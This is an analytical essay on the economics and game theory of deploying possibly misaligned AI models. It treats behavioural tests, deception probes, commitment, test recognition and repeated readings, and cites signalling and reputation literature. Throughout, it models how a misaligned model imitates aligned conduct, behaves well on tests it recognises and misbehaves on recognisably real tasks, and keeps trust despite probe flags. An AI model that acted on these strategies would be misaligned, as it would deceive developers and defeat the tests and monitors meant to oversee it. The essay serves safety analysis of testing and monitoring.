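If every misaligned model imitated, good behaviour would reveal nothing. The probability would stay at 0.8, the developer would deploy nothing, and the imitators would have paid 2 for no benefit. If no misaligned model imitated, good behaviour would prove alignment. The developer would deploy every well-behaved model, and a misaligned one could gain 8 by imitating. Neither situation can last, so the equilibrium is semi-separating, with misaligned models imitating a fraction *m* of the time. This fraction has to leave the developer indifferent about a model that passes:

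$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2m} = 0.9, \qquad m = \tfrac{4}{9} \approx 0.44.$$

The misaligned model must also be indifferent, or it would not mix. It is indifferent if the developer deploys well-behaved models with probability 0.2, because its expected gain from imitating, 0.2 × 10 = 2, then equals what it loses by imitating.

The developer's expected payoff is 0, because it is indifferent between deploying and rejecting the models that pass, and it rejects the rest. It would do equally well if it cancelled the test and deployed nothing.

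### Adding a reading

Now give the developer the reading from the earlier example, with a detection rate of *d* = 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Suppose every misaligned model imitates. As before, the probability of alignment is 0.93 without a flag and 0.22 with one, so the developer deploys unflagged models and rejects flagged ones. An imitator escapes the flag 30% of the time and expects 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, which beats the 0 it gets from misbehaving. So every misaligned model does imitate, and the developer expects

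$$0.8 \times 0.95 \times 1 \;-\; 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 9 \;=\; 0.22.$$

The behavioural test no longer catches any misaligned models, but the developer is better off than before. The table shows the equilibrium outcomes for 1,000 models, 800 aligned and 200 misaligned, at several detection rates and a fixed false-alarm rate of 0.05.

| Detection rate | Misaligned models that imitate | Aligned models deployed | Misaligned models deployed | Developer's payoff per model |
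|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reading | 89 | 160 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 169 | 304 | 34 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 760 | 60 | 0.22 |
| 0.85 | 5 | 762 | 1 | 0.75 |

A weak reading leads more misaligned models to imitate aligned ones but doesn't help the developer. If every misaligned model imitated at *d* = 0.5, a clean result would raise the probability of alignment to only 0.88, which is too low for deployment. Some misaligned models therefore still misbehave in the test, though fewer than before, and the developer remains indifferent about deploying the models that pass. This holds until *d* reaches about 0.58.

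At 0.7 the developer gains because it can deploy 600 more aligned models, but it also deploys more than three times as many misaligned ones. The developer's payoff already counts the harm from misaligned models, at 9 per model. But if that harm falls mostly on other people, they may be worse off with the reading than without it.

These results seem to conflict with a theorem about outside information. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) studies a sender that can spend resources to look better than it is, while the receiver also gets independent evidence. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, better independent evidence reduces the gain from falsification. A sender that knows the unfavourable truth expects the evidence to move the receiver's belief towards it, which undoes part of the effect of the falsification.

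The same thing happens to beliefs in the deployment game. Without a reading, the developer's belief about an imitator stays at 0.8 if all misaligned models imitate. With a reading at *d* = 0.7, the average belief about an imitator drops to 0.43. But while the sender's payoff in the theorem's application depends on the average belief, the misaligned model's payoff depends only on whether the belief ends up above 0.9. That never happens without the reading but happens 30% of the time with it, so the reading makes imitation more attractive even though it lowers the average belief.

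### The point where imitation stops paying

When the developer deploys every unflagged model and rejects every flagged one, an imitator expects *G*(1 − *d*) − *c*. Imitation therefore pays as long as

$$d < 1 - \frac{c}{G},$$

which is 0.8 here. The effect of crossing this point is abrupt. At a detection rate of 0.79, every misaligned model imitates and the developer expects 0.38. At 0.81, fewer than 3% imitate and the developer expects 0.75. Most of that improvement comes from the models' response to the tool, since the tool itself has barely changed.

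The breakpoint rises with the value of deployment to the misaligned model. If deployment were worth 100 to the model and the test still reduced its payoff by 2, the developer would need a detection rate of 0.98 to discourage imitation.

Even above the breakpoint, some imitation survives. If no misaligned model imitated, every well-behaved model would be aligned, and a flag on one of them would have to be a false alarm. The developer would then deploy flagged models as well, and imitation would pay again. So a few misaligned models must imitate to make the flags worth heeding. At *d* = 0.85, the odds that a flagged, well-behaved model is aligned equal the required 9 to 1 when

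$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.2 \times 0.85 \times m} = 9,$$

which gives an imitation rate of about 2.6%. The developer deploys about 6% of the flagged models that behaved well, just enough to leave a misaligned model indifferent about imitating.

A developer who could commit in advance to rejecting flagged models, however well they behaved, would remove this last incentive. An imitator's expected payoff would be 0.15 × 10 − 2 = −0.5, so no model would imitate. The developer's expected payoff would rise only from 0.753 to 0.76, too small a gain to justify much effort.

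Commitment is worth much more to a developer with a poorer tool. At *d* = 0.7, the developer already rejects every flagged model, and this doesn't deter imitators. If it also promises to deploy each unflagged model with probability two-thirds, an imitator's chance of deployment falls to 0.2, and a slightly stricter promise makes imitation a losing choice. The developer then expects about 0.51, more than twice the 0.22 it gets without a commitment. Even with no reading, a promise to deploy just under one in five of the models that pass would be worth nearly 0.16.

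The promise is hard to keep once it has deterred every imitator. The developer then knows that all the models that pass are aligned, but must still turn away a third of the unflagged ones. A developer under commercial pressure would want to deploy them, and a misaligned model that foresaw this would go back to imitating.

The reading can also fail to change the developer's decision because the developer is already too confident that the model is aligned. At a prior of 0.995, the odds of alignment are 199 to 1. A flag with *d* = 0.7 reduces them to about 14 to 1, a probability of 0.93, and the developer still deploys the model. Raising the detection rate to 1 wouldn't change this, since a false-alarm rate of 0.05 would leave the odds at 9.95 to 1. Every misaligned model imitates, the developer deploys all of them, and its expected payoff is 0.95.

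Ignoring the flag is reasonable given the developer's own payoffs. If the developer committed to rejecting flagged models at *d* = 0.85, it would deter all imitation, but its expected payoff would be only 0.945, because misaligned models are so rare that false alarms would reduce its payoff more than those models do. A lower false-alarm rate would help. With *d* = 0.7, the developer begins to act on flags once that rate drops below about 3.2%.

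### Grades and signals

Economists have studied a similar combination of chosen conduct and outside evidence in the job market. In the standard theory of signalling, able workers set themselves apart by taking on demanding education, which less able workers find harder. Daley and Green (2014), in *Market signaling with grades*, added a noisy grade that employers see alongside the worker's education. When the grade is informative enough, equilibria in which able and less able workers always choose different levels of education no longer pass the usual plausibility tests. With only these two types, both choose the same level if employers already think the worker is probably able, and otherwise their choices partly overlap.

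The deployment game has the same pattern. With a detection rate of 0.7, all misaligned models imitate if the prior for alignment is above about 0.74, but only 53% do at a prior of 0.6. The reason for pooling is different. In Daley and Green's model, the able worker cuts back on costly signals and relies partly on the grade, whereas the aligned model never changes its behaviour. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprising Importance of Grades*, which describes an earlier version of Daley and Green's work, gives car warranties as an example. Honda can offer a less generous warranty than Hyundai because independent ratings have already built up its reputation for reliability.

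*Testing the sender* (2021) models hiring by a firm that also runs its own tests. When the firm expects a worker to be a good fit, a poor fit would copy any effort that a good fit made, so the firm learns only from its tests. Likewise, the developer with *d* = 0.7 learns only from the reading, not from good behaviour.

A developer may be able to choose between readings with different strengths. In *Informative tests in signaling environments*, Weksler and Zik (2022) let the receiver pick a test before the sender acts. They found that a more informative test can make the sender's behaviour less informative, sometimes by so much that the receiver prefers the less informative one. They also found that, between two tests that mirror each other, the receiver always prefers the one whose low grades are more informative than its high grades.

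That preference doesn't carry over to the deployment game. The reading used so far flags 70% of misaligned models and 5% of aligned ones, so its flags are more informative than its clean results. Its mirror image flags 95% of misaligned models and 30% of aligned ones. It raises more false alarms, but it lowers the imitation rate from 100% to 14% and raises the developer's expected payoff from 0.22 to 0.55. In Weksler and Zik's model, the receiver can adjust its action a little for each change in belief, and both types can send costly signals. In the deployment game, the decision is all or nothing and the aligned type doesn't respond, so the detection rate matters more because it determines whether a misaligned model gains by imitating an aligned one.

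Outside evidence can also lead the best types to signal less than mediocre ones do. *Too cool for school?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) gives the example of a job applicant deciding whether to mention good school grades. High-ability and medium-ability applicants both have them. The employer will also hear from a former boss, who always praises high-ability workers, never praises low-ability ones, and praises medium ones half the time. Suppose the three types are worth 900, 700 and 400, there are equally many high and low types, and the employer assumes that only medium types mention their grades. A medium applicant gets 700 by mentioning them, but an average of 650 by staying silent. A high-ability applicant gets 900 by staying silent and only 700 otherwise. Feltovich and colleagues call staying silent countersignalling, and it shows confidence in what the former boss will say.

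They tested the idea on students, mostly at the University of Pittsburgh. When the outside evidence carried no information, high types sent the signal 11 times out of 12 in the final round. When it was informative, they sent it 7 times out of 16, although the theory predicted they never would. Medium types also signalled less often, which the theory did not predict, so the experiment only partly supports countersignalling.

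Countersignalling needs at least three types, so it can't occur in the deployment game. It could arise if aligned models differed in quality and chose how hard to try to impress a tester. An aligned model that expected a reading to clear it might skip displays of good conduct, and a developer who rewarded such displays would then favour weaker models.

### What a test costs the misaligned model

The breakpoint depends on *c*, the value that a misaligned model gives up by behaving in the test. If the model cares only about real outcomes and knows it is being tested, *c* is zero, and no detection rate below 1 will discourage it from imitating. Developers can try to raise *c* above zero by making tests hard to tell from real use, so that the model risks missing a real opportunity whenever it behaves.

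*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to an AI coding assistant that may plant security flaws if it is misaligned. A company initially puts the chance of misalignment at 50%. It runs the assistant on 1,000 tests, then deploys it on 10,000 real tasks only if the company finds no flaws in the tests.

A misaligned assistant that plans ahead and recognises the tests will pass all 1,000 and plant its flaws afterwards, so its test results are useless as evidence. If we naively assume instead that a misaligned assistant plants a flaw in 1% of tasks, whatever they are, we would conclude that passing every test reduces the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

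The outcome is better for the company if the assistant can't tell tests from real tasks and doesn't remember earlier ones. It then has to pick a single probability *p* of planting a flaw in each task. If it values each real flaw at 1 and everything else at 0, it maximises

$$(1-p)^{1000} \times 10{,}000\,p,$$

and the best choice is *p* = 1/1,001. It passes all the tests 37% of the time and then plants about ten flaws in real use. A pass raises the company's probability of alignment from 50% to about 73%, far less than the naive calculation suggests.

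More tests would not catch this assistant more often, because it plants flaws more rarely as the number of tests grows, which keeps its chance of passing close to 37%. But it would also plant flaws more rarely in real use, so with 10,000 tests it would plant about one flaw there instead of ten.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, considered a more hostile AI, one that would rather not be deployed than behave well in deployment. In their model it performs a single real task after *N* tests. It loses 1 if it behaves well on the real task and gains *R* if it behaves badly. When the developer requires a perfect test record, the AI behaves well on each task with probability

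$$\frac{N}{N+1} \cdot \frac{R}{R+1}.$$

With *R* = 4, this rate stays below 80% however many tests there are, because a higher rate would give deployment a negative value for the AI. Its chance of passing every test is therefore about 4% with ten tests and 0.4% with twenty. More tests make this AI more likely to be caught, because it won't keep behaving well just to be deployed.

### Tests that the model can partly recognise

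A real model will probably recognise some tests and some real tasks. Chen and colleagues model this by supposing that a test gives itself away with probability *s* and a real task with probability *t*. All other inputs look alike. A misaligned AI behaves on anything it knows is a test and misbehaves on anything it knows is real. On the inputs it can't place, it behaves well with probability

$$\frac{N}{N+1} \cdot \frac{R}{R+1} \cdot \frac{1}{1-t} \;-\; \frac{1}{N+1} \cdot \frac{s}{1-s},$$

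or with probability 0 or 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range.

Kovařík and colleagues use this model to explain why adding tests can be useless. If real tasks are often recognizable as real, the AI can wait for one it recognizes and behave well until then. It treats an ambiguous input as a probable test, since it would quite likely have recognized a real task. If tests are usually recognizable and real tasks aren't, an ambiguous input is probably real, and it's also the best opportunity the AI can expect. The AI then misbehaves on ambiguous inputs and risks getting caught.

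Under the formula, extra tests can even lower the chance of catching a misaligned AI. The table compares two cases with *R* = 4. In the first, a quarter of real tasks are recognizable as real, and tests are almost never recognizable as tests. In the second, 95% of tests are recognizable as tests, and real tasks are almost never recognizable as real.

| Number of tests | Chance of passing all tests, real tasks often recognisable | Chance of passing all tests, tests usually recognisable |
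|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 95% |
| 5 | 55% | 77% |
| 10 | 74% | 60% |
| 20 | 100% | 36% |

In the middle column, a long series of tests makes it too risky for the AI to misbehave on an ambiguous input, so it waits instead for a real task that it can recognise, which happens a quarter of the time. It is then less likely to misbehave once deployed than an AI that passed a short series, but the tests no longer reveal its type.

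A long enough series of tests catches almost every misaligned AI if *t*, the share of real tasks that are recognizable as real, is below 1/(*R* + 1), which is 20% in this example, and catches none if *t* is above it. Chen and colleagues also prove a more general result for developers who can commit to a testing policy. If every clue that might appear in deployment also has some minimum chance of appearing in a test, enough tests will expose nearly every misaligned AI, even when the clues are quite accurate.

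Chen and colleagues assume that the developer can't observe the AI's preferences, beliefs or strategy. A reading of the model's belief about being tested would relax that assumption and let the developer discard passes on tests that the model recognised, as in the earlier calculation about test awareness. This wouldn't be enough if the model waits to misbehave until it recognises a real task. Such a model also behaves well when it is unsure, so the developer would learn nothing about its type from a pass on an ambiguous test, and would need a test that the model firmly believes is a real task.

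The reading would therefore have to distinguish a model that is sure a task is real from one that has no belief either way. Anthropic's measurements of test awareness don't do this, because they count thoughts about tests, and a model can have no such thoughts without being sure the task is real. With a suitable reading, a developer could estimate *t* from real use of a similar earlier model and see whether further tests were worth running. The developer could also find out which clues convince the model that a task is real and plant them in tests. A model that expected this could no longer treat the clues as proof, and the result about clues that also appear in tests would apply.

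A reading of belief can suffer from the problem it addresses. Kovařík and colleagues point out that an advanced AI may know that developers use interpretability and may try to make it less informative, though they think this may be harder than fooling a standard benchmark.

### Erasing the memory of the test

A developer can stop a model from remembering its tests by running many copies from the same starting state or by resetting it after each task. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. Chen and colleagues asked how much a developer gains from it, and how much depends on being able to commit to a testing policy. The table applies their results to the stakes of the deployment game (a gain of 1, a loss of 9 and a prior of 0.8), with many tests that the AI can't distinguish from real tasks.

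| What the AI remembers | Developer can commit | Developer can't commit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing of earlier tasks | 0.8 if *R* = 4, 0.9 if *R* = 19 | 0.8 |
| All earlier tasks | 0.8 if *R* = 4, 0.9 if *R* = 19 | 0 |

The developer would get a payoff of 0.8 by identifying every model's type and deploying only the aligned ones. It can do better if the AI has *R* = 19, because such an AI wants deployment enough to behave well up to 95% of the time. The developer tolerates slightly more than 5% bad results in the tests and rejects anything worse. The misaligned AI then behaves just well enough to qualify, and deploying it brings the developer about 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. The threat of rejection is therefore worth more to the developer than even a perfect reading of type used only to screen out misaligned models.

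The threat works only if the developer can commit to it. If deploying a misaligned AI is profitable, the developer will want to deploy it whatever the tests show, so the AI has no reason to behave. Without commitment, the developer's payoff is at most 0.8.

By picking the number of tests at random, a developer can keep an AI that remembers its tasks unsure whether the next one is real. This works only if the developer can commit to the result of the draw, because the AI is certain to misbehave at some point in the sequence. If the draw sets deployment at that point, a developer with doubts will back out. Chen and colleagues show that when the AI remembers everything and the developer can't commit, testing never beats deciding on the prior alone. At these stakes, that means deploying nothing and earning 0.

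The deployment game without a reading gave the same result. In that game too, the misaligned model remembers the test and the developer cannot commit to a policy. Adding a reading left both conditions unchanged but raised the developer's payoff to 0.22 at a detection rate of 0.7 and to 0.75 at a rate of 0.85. A developer who cannot erase the model's memory or commit to a policy may therefore still benefit from looking inside the model.

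*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that testing based on imperfect recall relies on the AI being unable to tell a simulation from the real world. Chen and colleagues add that the developer has to simulate the task convincingly and judge correctly whether the AI did it well, and neither may be possible for valuable long-term work. Kovařík and colleagues show that if a misaligned AI can do some harm that the developer mistakes for compliance, it will never truly comply, and the tests will reveal at most its cruder misbehaviour.

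## Repeated readings and the patient imitator

In the deployment game, the developer took one reading and made one decision. A developer who keeps a model in service can continue taking readings. If the errors are independent, even a poor tool will eventually identify the model's type with near certainty, so imitation may seem to have no long-run benefit.

Wiseman (2009), in *Reputation and exogenous private learning*, studied a chain store whose entrants see a noisy signal of its type in every period, in addition to its past actions. In the limit, the signals reveal the type completely. But Wiseman showed that if they are noisy enough, a patient weak store still earns more than its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff its rivals can hold it to.

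### Why surprises no longer run out

In the standard game, the number of surprises is limited because each one raises the entrants' belief that the store is strong and nothing lowers it. Wiseman's signals are exogenous, so they depend on the store's type and not on its actions. If the store is weak, they lower the belief on average. Hu (2013), in *Reputation in the Presence of Noisy Exogenous Learning*, explains that the belief can therefore drift back to its old level after a surprise, and then another entrant comes in expecting the store to give way. This can happen infinitely many times.

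It can't happen too often, though. In Hu's version of the game, the store's payoffs are the same as before, but an entrant gains *b* if the store acquiesces and loses 1 if it fights. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, an entrant comes in only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most one half. Each fight therefore at least doubles the odds that the store is strong.

Suppose the signal reads "strong" or "weak" and is right 60% of the time. A "strong" signal multiplies the odds that the store is strong by 3/2, and a "weak" one multiplies them by 2/3. If the store is weak, the odds fall by about 8% in a typical period, so eight or nine periods of signals cancel one doubling. If entrants came in more often than once every eight or nine periods, the odds would climb until entry stopped. In the long run, entrants can therefore come in during at most 12% of periods.

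The entrants end up nearly certain that the store is weak, yet in most periods they still expect it to fight. If they often expected it to give way, its fights would keep surprising them, and their belief that it is strong would recover. Mailath and Samuelson point out that this depends on every signal being possible for both types. That belief may then become tiny, but it never reaches zero, so a surprise can always raise it again.

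In the same way, users could learn from readings that a model is almost certainly misaligned and still correctly expect it to behave well most of the time.

### A floor under the imitator's payoff

Hu extended Wiseman's result to a wide class of games and gave an explicit lower bound on what the strategic player earns in any Nash equilibrium:

$$U \ge V\big(-(1-\delta)\log \mu + \lambda\big).$$

- $U$ is the strategic player's average payoff per period.
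- $\delta$ is its discount factor, which is close to 1 for a patient player.
- $\mu$ is the observers' prior probability that they face the commitment type.
- $\lambda$ is the relative entropy of the signals, which measures how quickly they tell the strategic type from the commitment type.
- $V$ converts the observers' average forecasting error into the lowest payoff an imitator could receive. It never rises as the error grows.

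For a reading with detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, using natural logarithms,

$$\lambda = d \ln\frac{d}{f} + (1-d)\ln\frac{1-d}{1-f}.$$

This is how much one reading of a misaligned model lowers, on average, the log odds that the model is aligned. It is zero if the reading flags aligned and misaligned models equally often.

To prove the bound, Hu supposes that the strategic player copies the commitment type in every period. The proof compares the true distribution of everything observers see in the first $t$ periods with the distribution they would have forecast at the start. The relative entropy between the two is at most

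$$-\log \mu + t\lambda.$$

The first term is limited because the observers give weight $\mu$ to the commitment type, so their forecast can't be too far wrong about what that type would do. The second term arises because the imitator copies the commitment type's actions but not its signals, and each new signal adds $\lambda$.

This total acts as a budget for the observers' mistakes. Relative entropy has a property, the chain rule, that lets Hu divide the total into separate errors for each period. In the chain-store example, an entrant that comes in has given a fight a probability of at most one half. If the store then fights, this counts as an error of at least ln 2, so the budget limits how often entrants can come in. The store gets −1 in those periods and 2 in the others. Since it could always choose to copy the strong type, no equilibrium can give it less than

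$$2 - \frac{3\,\big[-(1-\delta)\ln\mu + \lambda\big]}{\ln 2}.$$

With a prior of 1% and signals that are 60% accurate, this floor is 1.45 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 1.63 at 0.999. As the discount factor approaches 1, the floor rises to 2 − 3λ/ln 2, or about 1.65. A low prior reduces payoffs only at the beginning, which matters less to a more patient player. But the signals keep arriving, so patience doesn't reduce their effect.

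| Accuracy of each signal | λ | Largest long-run share of periods with an entry | Guaranteed payoff for a very patient weak store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0% | 2 |
| 0.55 | 0.020 | 3% | 1.91 |
| 0.60 | 0.081 | 12% | 1.65 |
| 0.70 | 0.339 | 49% | 0.53 |
| 0.73 | 0.458 | 66% | 0.02 |

The bound falls to 0, the store's minmax payoff, just above an accuracy of 0.73 and is no longer useful. Wiseman's original bound was weaker. In this example, it gives 0.25 at an accuracy of 0.60 and reaches 0 at about 0.61.

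The threshold depends on the game. Mailath and Samuelson apply Hu's bound to their model of a firm that chooses high or low effort for each customer. The resulting floor on the firm's payoff is 2 − 2λ/ln 2. At an accuracy of about 0.70, the floor drops below 1, which is the payoff from low effort and a standard sale.

These numbers are lower bounds on the imitator's payoff, so the store may still earn 2 when the bound is zero. In an endless game, fighting every entry can be an equilibrium for a patient store even if everyone knows it is weak, because all later entrants would come in after a single lapse. More accurate readings remove a guarantee that depended on doubt about the type, but fear of losing trust can still sustain good behaviour. A model that everyone knew was misaligned might therefore behave well, provided it expected to keep benefiting from their trust.

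### One audit and a stream of readings

Hu's signals arrive in every period. Hu doesn't consider an audit that happens only once, but the proof extends to that case in one further step. A single reading adds its relative entropy to the budget once, so the total stays at −log μ + λ however long the game lasts. Averaged over time, it becomes

$$(1-\delta)\,(-\log\mu + \lambda),$$

which approaches zero as the player becomes more patient. A single audit works like a change in the prior, and a sufficiently patient imitator can overcome any prior above zero.

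In the earlier example, the reading flagged misaligned models at a rate of 0.7 and aligned ones at a rate of 0.05. A flag cut the probability that a model is aligned from 0.80 to 0.22, or odds of 2 to 7. If users have the chain-store entrants' payoffs, they withhold trust only when they think good behaviour is no more likely than bad. Each time the model behaves well while users withhold trust, the odds that it is aligned at least double. After two such periods the odds are at least 8 to 7, and users trust the model again. Even if a flag were a thousand times more likely from a misaligned model, an imitator would face at most eight periods of distrust.

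If the developer takes the same reading in every period and the errors are independent, the relative entropy λ is 1.50 per period, more than three times the 0.46 at which the chain store's guarantee disappears. Taking readings less often reduces λ in proportion. With readings in a random quarter of periods, λ is 0.375 and the guarantee is 0.38. With readings in a random twentieth of periods, the guarantee is 1.68.

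A model can easily overcome a flag only if it gets further chances to behave well in front of others. In the deployment game, a developer who rejected a flagged model gave it no such chance, so a single reading could matter a lot. The reading's effect fades if the developer releases the model anyway and then judges it by its conduct. Hu's guarantee also assumes that each observer acts only once, so it fits users better than a developer who plans ahead.

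Relative entropy can also rank tools differently from the deployment game. In that game, the developer did better with this reading's mirror image, because its detection rate of 0.95 deterred most imitation. But the mirror image has a false-alarm rate of 0.30, and its relative entropy is only 0.96, compared with 1.50 for the original. Over many readings, the original weakens the imitator's guarantee more because it rarely flags aligned models, so each flag is strong evidence. A developer might therefore want a sensitive tool for a single decision and a tool with few false alarms for continuous monitoring.

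A tool that detects lies rather than type has much less effect. The probe that flagged 94% of lies and 2% of truthful statements has a relative entropy of 3.45 if the misaligned model lies at every reading. If it lies at one reading in ten, the relative entropy drops to 0.105, and a patient imitator in the chain-store game is guaranteed 1.54. If it lies at one in a hundred, the guarantee is 1.99, almost the same as with no readings. This calculation assumes a fixed share of lies, although a model may be able to choose when to lie.

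### When the same mistake keeps recurring

Adding λ for every reading assumes that errors are independent once the type is known. Repeated readings of one model may not meet this condition, because they come from the same weights and usually from the same probe. If something harmless in an aligned model's activations resembles deception to the probe, it may do so again in later readings.

In an extreme case, 5% of aligned models set off the probe at every reading and the other 95% never do, while 70% of misaligned models always set it off and 30% never do. A developer who tested the probe once on each of many models would measure the familiar rates of 0.7 and 0.05. But further readings of the same model would add no information to the first.

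Hu's bound covers this case because it allows for several commitment types and applies to whichever one gives the imitator the highest guarantee. One type here is an aligned model that always sets off the probe, with a prior probability of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. A misaligned model that always sets it off produces the same readings, so the relative entropy between the two is zero. At a discount factor of 0.999, the imitator's guarantee in the chain-store game is 1.99. If the errors were independent, with the same error rates, the imitator would have no useful guarantee.

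In this example, however many times the probe flags the model, the flags can favour misalignment by at most 0.7 to 0.05, or 14 to 1. More generally, repeated readings can't fully expose an imitator if some aligned models produce the same long-run pattern of flags.

Experiments suggest that some errors recur. Haralambiev took readings before the models answered, while they were writing, and while they processed text without generating any. All three flagged the openly hostile "Liar" 96% to 100% of the time, but the last two used the same direction in the activations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tools. Misses can recur too. The probe that failed on the Bird Labs model's denials to free users would probably keep failing, however many times a free user asked.

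Researchers have measured correlated errors more carefully in panels of language models that judge the same material. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) gave nine models 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each pair was the majority view of 100 people. If the judges' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair on average.

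Kohli summarised this with a formula for the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth when the average correlation between their errors is φ:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}.$$

With nine judges and a correlation φ of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

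Looking inside models doesn't necessarily make their errors more independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared written answers with linear probes on 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the written answers. Two probes accepted the same false claim less often than two written answers did (9.1% of false claims compared with 13.3%), but only because the probes were more accurate.

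The probability that two readings both make an error follows from their error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation $\rho$ between the errors:

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two readings each miss 30% of misaligned models and falsely flag 5% of aligned ones. If their errors are independent, both readings will miss 9% of misaligned models and falsely flag 0.25% of aligned ones. If their errors have a correlation of 0.28, those rates rise to 15% and 1.6%.

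If Kohli's formula also applied to repeated readings with this correlation, a thousand of them would be worth fewer than four independent ones. But Kohli studied different models judging the same items, as did Gorbett and colleagues, whereas a developer would read one model on different occasions. New conversations could make the errors more independent, while the shared weights and probe could make them less so. To find out, a developer could take many readings of each of several models of known type and check whether the false alarms are concentrated in a few models.

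Using different tools might help, but their accuracy matters too. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. The share of false claims that both probes accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first kind but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second.

Consistency checks can also miss errors that the readings share. Gorbett and colleagues presented each claim together with its opposite, so a probe that accepted both had to be wrong about one. But their probes often passed this check by accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. So if a developer rephrases a question and gets the same reading, that doesn't show that the reading is right.

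### A flag that no aligned model sets off

If a flag sometimes occurs for misaligned models and never for aligned ones, the first flag proves that the model is misaligned. The probability of alignment falls to zero, and later good conduct can't raise it because Bayes' rule multiplies the existing probability. Relative entropy is infinite in this case, which Hu excludes by assumption.

Even a very low detection rate would remove the guarantee an imitator gets from doubt about its type, however patient the imitator was. If each reading independently had a 1% chance of exposing a misaligned model, the flag would almost surely appear eventually, after 100 readings on average.

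Evidence that only aligned models can produce has a much weaker effect on an imitator. Suppose a reading clears an aligned model 5% of the time and never clears a misaligned one. Because aligned models also fail to get clearance 95% of the time, the relative entropy is only 0.051, and a patient imitator in the chain-store game is still guaranteed 1.78.

Current probes sometimes flag honest behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a 1% false-alarm rate. If a developer treated that rate as zero, so that one flag counted as proof of misalignment, 500 independent readings would falsely expose more than 99% of aligned models. Testing can't easily establish that a rate is zero, because a tool with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 300 readings of aligned models.

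### Unknown and misjudged error rates

So far, the observers have known how to interpret their signals. *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring* (Deb and Ishii, 2025) studies a long-lived player who knows how its actions produce signals while its observers don't. The motivating example is a firm that makes environmentally friendly products. Buyers can see its eco-label but don't know whether such labels mean anything.

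In the model's simplest case, there are two possible monitoring systems. Good behaviour under the first produces exactly the same signals as bad behaviour under the second. Observers want to trust the player only if they are at least two-thirds sure that it is behaving well and that the first system is in place. They can never use the signals to distinguish a committed player under the first system from a strategic player who always misbehaves under the second, so the odds between these two possibilities never change.

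If the two systems are equally likely and the chance that the player is committed is below 40%, the game has an equilibrium in which nobody ever trusts the player. A strategic player who switched to good behaviour under the first system would only convince observers that it was misbehaving under the second, so patience doesn't help it.

Deb and Ishii restore the reputation guarantee by adding commitment types that alternate between actions that reveal the monitoring system and actions that observers value. These types must keep returning to the revealing actions, because a long demonstration at the start isn't enough in general.

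Uncertainty about a reading of type has the opposite effect and protects an imitator. Suppose a probe flags a model 70% of the time. The model may be misaligned, or it may be aligned while the probe is oversensitive and flags aligned models at that rate too. The developer can't tell which explanation is right by taking more readings of the same model. If the prior probability is 0.8 for alignment and 0.05 for an oversensitive probe, the second explanation has a prior probability of 0.04, as in the example of recurring errors. A patient imitator can rely on this doubt just as it relied on the aligned models that always set off the probe. The developer could remove the doubt by testing the probe on models of known type, if those models are similar enough to this one.

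Tests on known examples can still mislead a developer about what a probe measures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained on models instructed to be honest or deceptive. If a model lies if and only if it has deceptive instructions, a probe that only detects the instructions gets a perfect score as a lie detector. In one control, the probes read activations from inserted responses that made no claim, and they still identified which instruction the model had received. A high score on such a test doesn't show how often the probe would flag a model that lies without being instructed to.

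A wrong estimate of a probe's false-alarm rate can make additional readings harmful. Suppose a developer believes that a probe flags aligned models 1% of the time and misaligned ones 10% of the time, but the true rate for aligned models is 5%. An aligned model's readings will then look more like what the developer expects from a misaligned one. If the developer starts with a probability of 0.80 that the model is aligned, a typical run of 100 readings lowers it to about 0.25, and a run of 200 lowers it to about 0.03. With these assumed rates, more readings tend to move the developer toward the wrong answer whenever the true false-alarm rate is above about 4%.

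Vong (2026) makes a stronger claim about such mistakes in *The fragility of reputation effects*. In the main example, high effort by a firm produces a good quality report with probability *p* and low effort with probability *q*. Consumers know these rates but think a firm committed to high effort would do slightly better than *p*. No firm can meet that standard, even a committed one. Vong's theorem states that a patient strategic firm then loses the whole benefit of reputation, however small the consumers' mistake. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5, its payoff could be at most 1.33, compared with a guarantee of almost 2 if consumers made no mistake.

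This theorem appears to conflict with the method behind Hu's bound. If consumers expect good reports 81% of the time from a committed firm, and a strategic firm that always works hard gets them 80% of the time, each report raises the limit on total forecasting error by only 0.00032. A consumer who refuses the expensive product must expect a good report at most 65% of the time, which is a forecasting error of at least 0.054. Consumers can therefore refuse in only about 0.6% of periods. A very patient firm that always works hard then earns at least 1.99, so it can't be true that every equilibrium gives it at most 1.33.

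The doubtful step in Vong's proof seems to be treating a vanishing belief in commitment as if it had no effect on what the firm can earn. In Hu's argument, even a tiny belief is enough for a sufficiently patient firm if the belief shrinks slowly, and here it shrinks very slowly. A large misjudgement would make it shrink faster and could remove the guarantee.

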